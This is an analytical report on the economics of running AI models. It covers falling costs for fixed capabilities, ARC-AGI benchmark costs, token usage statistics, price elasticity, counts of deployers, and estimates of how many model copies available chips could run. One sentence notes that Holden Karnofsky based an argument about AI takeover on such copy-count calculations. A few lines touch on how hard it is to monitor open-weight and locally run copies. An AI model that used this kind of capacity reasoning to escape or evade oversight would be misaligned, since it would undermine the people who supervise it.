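Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026 and accepted much of his argument. He agreed that extra inference often seems a better use of computing than extra RL for tasks a model can already do with enough thinking. He also agreed that the harder tasks RL makes possible often need more steps, which cost money every time the model is used.

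He objects that the cost of any given capability falls over time. Every model in Ord's analysis of METR's data was among the best when it came out, so the analysis doesn't measure how cheap the same work later becomes. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If it costs $50,000 to build a copy of some complex web application with the first AI able to do it, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or $10,000 and $2,000 at the slower one.

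His measured example compares o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, where the cost of reaching the same score fell about threefold in eight months. That pace is about fivefold per year, the bottom of his range. The example bears directly on Ord's argument because the newer model reached the score with much shorter reasoning. Anthropic likewise made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

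Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. In one study, a newer RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a common older one. If that held for the leading models, the square in Ord's relation would disappear, and scaling up RL would help about as much as scaling up answer length by the same factor. But Denain notes that the study used far less computing than o1 or o3.

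He concedes that the fall in costs could slow as models approach the smallest size that works for a general agent, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it by overstating what distilled models can do. He calls 5 to 10 a very rough figure. Ord and Denain can both be right about costs, because Ord describes the price of a new ability when it first appears and Denain describes how that price changes afterwards.

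### What o3's record costs now

The ARC-AGI benchmark has the best-documented case of a very expensive first result. Its tasks are visual puzzles that a system has not seen before, so they test reasoning more than memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the foundation that runs the benchmark tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each. The foundation could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

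At first the more expensive run seemed to cost about $3,000 a puzzle. In spring 2025, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the foundation now thought the cost might be $30,000. In December 2025 the foundation settled on $4,560. The run used about 57 million tokens a puzzle, and the estimates differed only in the assumed price per token. The price had to be assumed because OpenAI had never sold the preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

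| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The third row comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* and the last from its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). A cheaper model may have matched Opus 4.8 before July, so the last step doesn't measure a two-month fall in price.

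The cost fell about 230,000-fold in the 19 months between o3's best score and DeepSeek's. A lower price per token accounts for roughly 300-fold of that. The foundation priced o3 at $80 per million tokens, while DeepSeek charges $0.27 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026). The remaining 770-fold comes from using fewer tokens. For two cents, DeepSeek's model can write at most about 74,000 tokens, not much more than the 56,000 in one of o3's 1,024 attempts.

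So o3's second score was expensive mainly because OpenAI used a very large number of attempts to gain the last 12 points. The cheaper run is a fairer starting point. DeepSeek's model beats that run's 75.7% even at low effort, so the cost of that score has fallen at least 1,300-fold, or about 85-fold a year. That rate is still far above the 13-fold average, but close to the 75-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for scores that models had only just reached.

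By 2026, developers had also had time to prepare for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar capability but did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, including ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. This fits Denain's worry about benchmarks. But the result doesn't depend on one model. In ARC Prize's *Results*, 30 of the 37 entries with an ARC-AGI-1 score between June and November 2026 reached 87.5% or more. One of them, Qwen3.8 27B, scored exactly 87.5% and is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

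### The new record and its bill

The most expensive results now come from a new test, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of small games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Around June, Opus 4.8 set the record with 1.5%, at a cost of about $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for $26,098 in the standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

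The test set has 55 games, so the better run cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it. Astra's near-perfect run therefore cost about 19 times as much per game as paying a person who finished. It used fewer moves than the typical human player on most levels.

More reasoning made these runs cheaper. In the standard set-up, Astra's run with reasoning switched off cost $49,791, almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort, and scored only 35.2%. A model that reasons before it moves probably wastes fewer moves, and each wasted move sends more text through the model. The longer chains of thought that Ord describes can therefore save money on long jobs, even though they make a single answer more expensive. The software that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from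 $26,098 to $17,332 and raised the score to 98.6%.

### Few copies at the frontier, many behind it

On a fixed budget, the number of copies a user can run depends on the choice of model. Suppose a company has $1 million and can afford 20 tasks at $50,000 each with the best model available. At Denain's rates, the same money would buy 100 to 200 tasks at the level of the best model of a year earlier, and 500 to 2,000 at the level of two years earlier. The multiples are smaller if the limit is chips instead of money. *The Price of Progress* attributes a threefold yearly gain in output to algorithms. At that rate, the chips that complete 20 frontier tasks could complete about 60 at the level of a year earlier and 180 at the level of two years earlier.

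The number of copies used per task also changed. The o3 run took about 14 minutes per puzzle and wrote 57 million tokens in that time, or about 69,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of the 1,024 attempts must have run at once, at about 67 tokens a second each. Reaching that score took about a thousand copies per puzzle in late 2024 but only one copy of a cheap model in 2026, which left the other copies free for other work.

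Cheap models also get better without costing more. DeepSeek's July update has the same design and price as the previous version, but its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 50, 7 points behind the best open-weight model of the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The DeepSeek model's parameters take up 167 GB, so it needs about three H100s, which a small company can easily afford.

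A cheap model can still be far behind the best models on unfamiliar work. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, four points below the best models, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, less than a tenth of Astra's score in the standard set-up. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A fixed budget buys far more copies of these models than of Astra, but in autumn 2026 no number of them had been shown to substitute for it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

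Gaps of this kind have closed quickly before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the foundation's yearly contest, whose winning systems are open source and can run offline. The best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Contestants built their systems for these puzzles, so a high score doesn't make the systems general agents. But as recently as July, the leading companies' best result on ARC-AGI-2 was about 92%.

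## Usage records: tokens processed, demand and the number of deployers

When a task gets cheaper, users can run more copies, switch to a better model or keep the savings. Prices alone don't show which they choose, so any estimate of the number of AI copies in use also needs usage records. The companies that run the models have the best records but publish only a few totals.

### Token volumes

Google has published one of the longest series of token counts. Across all its products, it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and about 3,200 trillion in May 2026. That is a 49-fold rise in the first year and a 6.7-fold rise in the second. Google had only just begun to put AI summaries above its search results across the US in May 2024, so much of the first year's growth probably came from Google running a model on searches that people were already making.

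The number of tokens processed through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, is better evidence of outside demand. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announces the number per minute with its quarterly results, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the last five figures. The right-hand column shows them as monthly totals.

| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Tokens per month |
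|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 7 billion | about 300 trillion |
| Fourth, 2025 | over 10 billion | about 440 trillion |
| First, 2026 | 16 billion | about 700 trillion |
| Second, 2026 | 22 billion | about 960 trillion |
| Third, 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 1,400 trillion |

Google's API use grew about 4.6-fold in the year. In May 2026 it accounted for between 22 and 30% of the tokens Google processed, so most still came from Google's own products.

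Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View that the world processes 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's volume. Epoch AI estimates that both volumes are growing around tenfold a year, faster than Google's own figures for May 2025 and May 2026 imply.

China's National Data Administration reported that the country used about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 30 trillion a day by the end of June 2025. The later figure is about 900 trillion a month, nearly twice what Google processed in May 2025.

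The OpenRouter marketplace served over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, roughly what Google processed in one week of May that year. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate its share of the inference market at just under 1%. Researchers use it because it has data on the model, price and length of individual requests, which the large providers mostly keep private. Its customers have signed up to a service for comparing models, so they may well respond more to prices than most buyers do.

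### What a token count leaves out

Most of the tokens in these totals are input, the text given to a model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025, with access to data about each request but not to its text. The average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, so about 94% of the tokens were input. Google's totals very likely include both input and output too. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026 would include only about 130 million output tokens.

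Requests have also grown longer. The average input on OpenRouter rose from about 1,500 tokens at the start of the study's data, when the average output was about 150, to about 6,000 later. Most of the increase comes from programming, which has long inputs and grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Some of the rise in token volume therefore reflects longer requests rather than more of them.

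Agents inflate the token count further because they resend their whole history at every step. In the 30-step coding job described earlier, a provider that counts cached text the same way as new text would record 19 times as much input as the agent gathered.

A large company's total can look very different after these corrections. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Assuming 25 input tokens per output token, Epoch AI estimates that this comes to around a million output tokens per employee per day. A single copy writing 35 tokens a second would produce that many in about eight hours.

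Reasoning tokens add to the totals too. The share of OpenRouter's tokens that went through reasoning models rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to over half by November. This share includes those models' input tokens, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic was reasoning.

The totals also count a token from a very small model the same as one from a very large model. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026 free users of Google's Gemini app could use only Flash-Lite, the app's smallest model. By moving users to a smaller model, a company can process more tokens while doing less computing.

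### Price elasticity and the Jevons effect

Economists describe how buyers respond to price with an elasticity, written ε here. It is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it stays constant, then:

use = k × price^(−ε)

spending = price × use = k × price^(1 − ε)

Here k is a constant that sets the size of the market. A price cut lowers total spending when ε is below 1 and raises it when ε is above 1, because use then grows by more than enough to offset the lower price. This rise in spending is called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, AI models that need less computing per token could increase the number of chips in use.

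Three estimates of ε, the price elasticity of demand, differ widely for AI. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted the total use of each model on OpenRouter against the average price customers paid after caching discounts. On average, models with a 10% lower price had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

That comparison is between cheap models and expensive ones, which are usually better. Customers paid about $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.05 for Qwen 2 7B, a small and much older model, yet Claude had roughly 9,000 times the usage. The low price evidently didn't make buyers want more of a weak model. This is little evidence of how Claude's usage would have changed if its own price had fallen.

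Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at one model at a time. The hosts of an open-weight model change their prices from day to day. The model stays the same when a host cuts its price, so the change in that host's traffic is a cleaner measure of the response to price. They find elasticities just above 1.

For the market as a whole the figure should be lower, because a customer who moves from one host to a cheaper one adds to the second host's traffic without using any more tokens. The paper concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run. But the short run here is a matter of days, and a firm that builds a new product because tokens have become affordable will take months. The paper also acknowledges that it can't fully rule out that demand was moving the prices.

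*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has the highest figure, an estimated elasticity of 1.42. The paper simulates a market, halves the price and measures how much use rises. The result depends on how the simulated buyers are assumed to behave, so it shows that a Jevons effect is possible under those assumptions but can't show that one has happened.

The difference between these figures is enormous over a year in which the price falls 13-fold:

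| Estimate | Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | 0.06 | 1.2 times as many | down by about 90% |
| Demirer and colleagues | about 1 | about 13 times as many | about the same |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | 1.42 | 38 times as many | 2.9 times as much |

### Spending rose, but other things changed too

Spending on AI rose sharply while prices fell. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from recent sales. This revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. The last figure is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

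The formula above gives the elasticity that would produce such growth if price were the only cause. When the price falls by a factor P and spending rises by a factor S:

ε = 1 + ln(S) / ln(P)

In 2025 spending rose about 4.7-fold. The implied price elasticity of demand is 1.6 if prices fell 13-fold, and 3.2 if they fell twofold, as in the OECD's index. On OpenRouter the average price per token hardly changed over 2025, so the formula gives no usable answer. Because the elasticity depends so much on the choice of price index, it doesn't measure how buyers behave.

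Revenue growth also casts doubt on the idea that a fixed budget is stretching over 13 times as many tokens. If the world's token use grew about tenfold a year while revenue grew between 4.7-fold (in 2025) and 7.5-fold (the annual pace in 2026), revenue per token fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1 a year. Most of the extra tokens would then have come with extra spending. The comparison is rough because the revenue belongs to two companies, while the tokens include free searches on Google.

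Better models, rather than falling prices, may explain the growth in revenue. You and Bye date the acceleration to late 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and coding agents may have passed a threshold of usefulness. They compare this to OpenAI's earlier growth, from $28 million of revenue in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product, to an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. They also consider diffusion, meaning that more people take up what models can already do. They expect diffusion to slow after a few years, while growth from better models could last as long as the models keep improving.

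Customers spent part of the savings from lower prices on better models. The capability score of the median model in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage from the published version of the Demirer paper quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

Customers don't always buy the best model. Willison cites Ramp's data on American companies' spending on Anthropic models in July 2026, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% and the more expensive Fable 5 for only 8.0%. Fable's share of tokens must have been smaller still, because each token cost more. Willison thinks the price put buyers off, but Fable had been on sale for less than two months, so some customers may not have switched yet.

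Demirer and colleagues found that demand for capability also differs by kind of work. Programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who use models for role-play or translation mostly choose much weaker ones. A fall in the price of last year's capability probably matters a good deal to role-play and translation users and less to programmers.

There is some direct evidence that cheap models create new use. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 came out, their use grew without an immediate drop in the use of other models, so much of their traffic was probably new. Both were cheap, and xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 away for a time. In contrast, when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mainly took customers from the previous Sonnet. Aubakirova and colleagues think making some models cheap and fast led people to send longer texts and run more attempts, though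 they didn't test this formally.

Elasticity estimates from a marketplace miss the effect of lower costs on the use of free services. Someone who searches on Google pays nothing for the AI summary, so a lower cost affects only how often Google runs the model and how large a model it uses. In April, Google's chief executive said that the cost of the main AI answers in Search had fallen by more than 30% since the switch to Gemini 3 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). By July, more than a billion people a month were using AI Mode, the conversational version of Search.

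The best test of how demand responds to price would follow one model through a large price cut, such as the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. With an elasticity of 1, Luna's traffic would rise fivefold and its revenue would stay the same. A researcher would still have to subtract traffic from customers who switched from other models. A chip shortage could also hide some of the demand, because usage records don't include tokens the provider couldn't serve. Google described itself as supply constrained in July 2026.

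The evidence so far indicates that use and spending have both grown quickly, partly because of lower prices. Nobody has shown that lower prices alone would have raised spending.

### Counting deployers

The companies count their customers in different ways, and most of the figures are either very large and loose or small and precise.

Under a loose definition, deployers could include the more than 9 million developers a month who were building with Google's models by July 2026, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. More than 2.4 million people a week used Antigravity, Google's platform for programming with agents, and developers had downloaded Google's kit for building agents nearly 70 million times. The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by October, but most of them are better described as users than as deployers, since Google runs the model and sets its instructions.

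The most precise figures are for the largest buyers. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, and more than 2,000 had passed 100 billion. Thirty-five had reached 10 trillion by April. The investor Tunguz reports that Microsoft projected more than 250 customers would each process over a trillion tokens a year. The company blog remio, a weaker source, gives the number of Anthropic customers that spend over $1 million a year.

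| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud customers above 1 trillion tokens in a year | 330 (April 2026) | nearly 500 (July 2026) |
| Anthropic customers above $1 million a year | 500 (February 2026) | over 1,000 (April 2026) |
| Companies and groups with models on OpenRouter | 43 (January 2025) | 85 (December 2025) |
| Gemini app monthly users | 650 million (third quarter, 2025) | over 1 billion (third quarter, 2026) |
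| Downloads of Google's open Gemma models | over 500 million (April 2026) | over 900 million (July 2026) |

The number of customers above a fixed token threshold can rise without any new customers if existing ones use more. A firm that went from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion tokens would enter Google's count without being a new deployer. Google measures new business separately, and Pichai said in July that the company was winning cloud customers at more than twice the rate of a year earlier.

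User growth accounts for only part of the growth in tokens. The Gemini app's users increased by 54% in a year when API traffic rose more than fourfold. App users and API customers are different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that heavier use per customer contributed more than new customers did.

Surveys give a better idea of how common agents are among ordinary firms. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with one. These answers are self-reported, and "scaling" can mean almost anything from one department to the whole company. The figures are also more than a year old and predate the surge in coding agents.

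Firms tend to rely on one model. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most firms using more than one still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, probably because they were trying out the others.

The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and in late 2025 none of the top ten models had existed ten months earlier. An inspector tracking which models a thousand firms were running would need to ask them again every few months.

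Closed models account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so their developers could in principle monitor most of that use. Nagle and Yue put their average share at 80% and their price at about six times that of open models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the traffic by late 2025, slightly more than Demirer and colleagues found. More than half of the open-weight tokens were used for role-play and storytelling, and about 15 to 20% for programming. Open models often have looser content filters, which may be one reason the share for role-play and storytelling is so high.

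These shares leave out every copy that runs on someone's own machine. The 900 million Gemma downloads give only a rough indication of how many people run such copies, because one developer can download a model dozens of times, automated test systems download it again with each run, and many people never open the file. If one download in a thousand led to regular use, there would be 900,000 such deployers, none of whom would depend on an account that a company could close.

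### How soon others can run the same capability

The number of organisations that can run a model of a given capability jumps when an open-weight model reaches that level. Until then, only the few companies that own such a model, and their partners, run copies of it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about four months overall. The gap in cyber tasks was six to seven months in October 2026. These lags are averages over many models, and a single comparison can look quite different. In May, for example, Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index but only matched GPT-5, which was nine months old.

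People quickly adopt good open models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that new ones from companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax gained a substantial share of use within weeks of release. By late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter of open-weight traffic, whereas a year earlier two DeepSeek models accounted for over half.

Few individuals own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K2.6. Models that fit on one consumer graphics card lag further behind the best models of any kind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to twelve months for models that run on a single top-end gaming card.

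The scores given earlier are roughly consistent with that. Microsoft's Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters and fits easily on such a card, matched GPT-4o on science questions seven months after GPT-4o's release. Its lower rating in conversation suggests a longer lag in general usefulness. In the second half of 2026, Qwen3.8 27B equalled the record that the o3 preview set on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, a lag of between 18 and 23 months. Another small model may have matched that record sooner.

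A gaming card that costs a few thousand dollars can run a model close to the best of a year or two ago, at least on the kinds of work that benchmarks cover. Once someone owns the card, each token costs only electricity, so they have little reason to switch a copy off when the job is done.

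## Calculations of how many copies could run

Someone with one good graphics card can keep a copy running all day, and the world's data centres can keep millions running. However much customers are willing to spend, the total can't exceed what the chips can carry. Most estimates of that ceiling use some version of one formula:

copies = usable computation per second ÷ (computation per token × tokens per second per copy)

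The word "usable" is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and perform far fewer operations than their makers advertise.

### GPT-4 on the chips that trained it

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the formula to GPT-4 by supposing that OpenAI turned the chips that had trained the model over to running it. He took the training run to be 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP, in the field's shorthand) over 115 days:

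3 × 10^25 ÷ (115 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations per second

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from a rule of thumb that training works best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with P parameters needs 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², operations. A total of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore implies 500 billion parameters. Running the model takes two operations per parameter, or 10^12 per token. The chips could therefore write 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Davidson has also described the speed as ten words a second, but ten tokens is about seven and a half words.

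The model's size drops out of this calculation, because a bigger model takes proportionally more work both to train and to run. If D is the number of training tokens, t the length of the training run in seconds and s the speed of each copy, then:

copies = (6 × P × D ÷ t) ÷ (2 × P × s) = 3D ÷ (t × s)

With 10 trillion training tokens, this calculation again gives about 300,000 copies. It also explains why Davidson expects each generation to bring more copies. He assumes that GPT-5 has ten times the parameters of GPT-4 and ten times the training data, so the chips that train it could run 3 million copies. If GPT-6 is scaled up in the same way, its training chips could run 30 million. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the count rises with the square root of the training computation, so errors in the computation estimate change the count less than proportionally. A later estimate for GPT-4 of 2 × 10^25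 operations, a third lower, reduces the count only to about 250,000.

The assumption about how much computation future models will need per token matters much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the cost of a token would stay roughly flat as models improved, because better algorithms would offset the models' greater size. He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matched people. For a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations over 100 days, roughly the size that past growth implies for 2027, Davidson's rule gives 4 million copies at 10 tokens a second. Assuming a flat 10^12 operations per token gives 46 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in 2024 of millions of instances, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The writer Holden Karnofsky has based an argument about AI takeover on a similar calculation.

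All of these estimates assume that the chips used for training would run inference at the speed they reached in training. Chips usually run slower than that during inference. If they ran at 10% of their rated speed during inference and had run at 40% during training, Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies would fall to 75,000.

### From tokens to workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of model output needed to match one person's working day, on tasks the model can do.

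The estimate starts with tokens per day, calculated in two ways. The first uses OpenAI's computing capacity, which was equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. OpenAI used about 44% of this, or the equivalent of 480,000 chips, for inference. At 5 to 30% of their rated speed, that many chips perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could therefore process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

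The second method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which was 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before. That growth suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for the API, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

The calculation also divides by the number of tokens in a human working day, which is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Another method is to count the tokens GPT-5 needs for a job that takes a person an hour. On METR's software tasks, it typically needs 100,000 to 1 million, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

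| Tokens per human working day | Basis | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 79 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | METR tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The METR figures seem the better guide for programming because they come from a model doing the work, but they may be far off for other jobs. GPT-5 translates a text with many fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure implies a human translator would need.

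The token total may also be too high for this purpose. Four thousand tokens is a lot for one chat message, since the average reply on OpenRouter is well under 1,000. If most of the 4,000 is text the model only reads, GPT-5 writes far fewer than 19 trillion tokens a day, and dividing 19 trillion by a person's thinking speed gives too many workers.

An older method divides the computing capacity by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain figure, 10^25 operations a day are enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the estimate is only 60 times the unrounded figure and 70 times the rounded one. Part of that gap comes from working hours, because a simulated brain that never slept would work three eight-hour shifts a day. The 116,000 brains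 would therefore do the work of about 350,000 people, one-twentieth of 7 million.

Seven million copies is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that. GPT-5 was also cheap on tasks it could do. For example, an hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

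The number of copies is different from the number of workers, though the two happen to be close here. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for 6.3 million copies at 35 tokens a second. Each copy would write 3 million tokens a day. That is the daily work of 13 people based on human thinking speed, but less than half of one person's daily work at the high end of the METR range.

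The formula can also show how much each input matters. Each row of the table changes one input from a middle case with 480,000 H100-equivalents, each rated at 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. In the middle case, OpenAI could run 11 million copies, assuming that the chips reach 12% of their rated speed, that a token takes 300 billion operations and that each copy writes 35 tokens a second.

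| Input changed | Low case | Copies | High case | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents for inference | 350,000 | 8 million | 620,000 | 14 million |
| Usable share of rated speed | 5% | 4.6 million | 30% | 27 million |
| Operations per token | 600 billion | 5.5 million | 100 billion | 33 million |
| Tokens per second per copy | 430 | 0.9 million | 10 | 38 million |

The number of chips is the easiest input to check and affects the result least. The speed of each copy affects it most, and the company running the model can change that speed within hours.

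### Trading copies for speed

The compute forecast of AI 2027 estimates how many copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters an imagined inference chip of 2027 could run, and how fast. Of the chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory, the model takes up 5 at 4 bits per parameter and other needs take 1.8. The remaining 11 can hold the stored results of 440 conversations. To write the next token of all 440, the chip has to read the model and the stored results, which together are 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each conversation generates 45 tokens a second. Counting each conversation as one copy, a thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies.

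The same thousand chips could work in groups of ten, with one model spread across each group and only ten conversations per group. A group has to read 5.3 terabytes to write one token in each conversation, and it can read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 copies together write 1.35 million tokens a second, compared with 20 million in the first arrangement. Making each copy 30 times faster reduces total output by more than nine tenths, which is worthwhile only for long chains of steps that each depend on the one before.

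AI 2027 predicts that a company will choose a point in between. Its table for the last quarter of 2027 gives 600,000 copies of a smaller model, with 2 trillion parameters, each running at 430 tokens a second. The forecast's summary instead gives a million copies at 500 words a second, which is about 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

The company in this forecast could run far more copies than it does. It has 15 million H100-equivalents by then but uses only 6% of them to run its AI researchers. If it ran more, they would have too little computing for their experiments, which already take 35%. Training and generating training data take another 42%, and outside customers get 13%. An estimate that assumes every chip is running copies can therefore be too high by a factor of ten or more, even if its other assumptions are right.

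The number of copies can also be calculated from electricity use. The forecast assumes 550 watts per H100-equivalent, so the million that run the researchers draw 550 megawatts, or one megawatt for every 1,100 copies. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a computer system and finds the largest number the system can run at once without falling below set speeds. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt. Such a test replaces three of the formula's guesses with one measurement, though only for the models and systems tested.

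### Chips shipped through 2027

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiply by the number of agents that one chip can run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model.

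The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of late 2026. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That implies 33 to 167 million agents, because an agent running all 168 hours of the week works about 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

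According to the article's subtitle, AI agents will outnumber US workers. That is true of the DeepSeek figure and the top of the frontier range, but the bottom of the range, 33 million, is well below the roughly 135 million Americans who work full time. The claim about hours is better supported, because even 140 million full-time equivalents outnumber the country's 100 million knowledge workers.

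Both ranges assume that every chip is in place and running agents around the clock. Data centres take time to build, and developers need chips for training. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers, which would leave 7 to 33 million frontier agents. They calculate that these would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

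So either demand will grow faster, many of the agents will have no paying work, or prices will fall. Duane McMullen, a reader, commented under the article that API prices have been halving every quarter, which makes current prices a poor basis for estimating 2027 revenue. Lower prices would bring the revenue estimate closer to the trend without changing the number of agents the chips can run.

Who could run these copies depends on who has the computing power. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Their share could grow. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company's share alone rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the US since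 2022 and about 10% to China.

### How quickly chip capacity grows

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown but says it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

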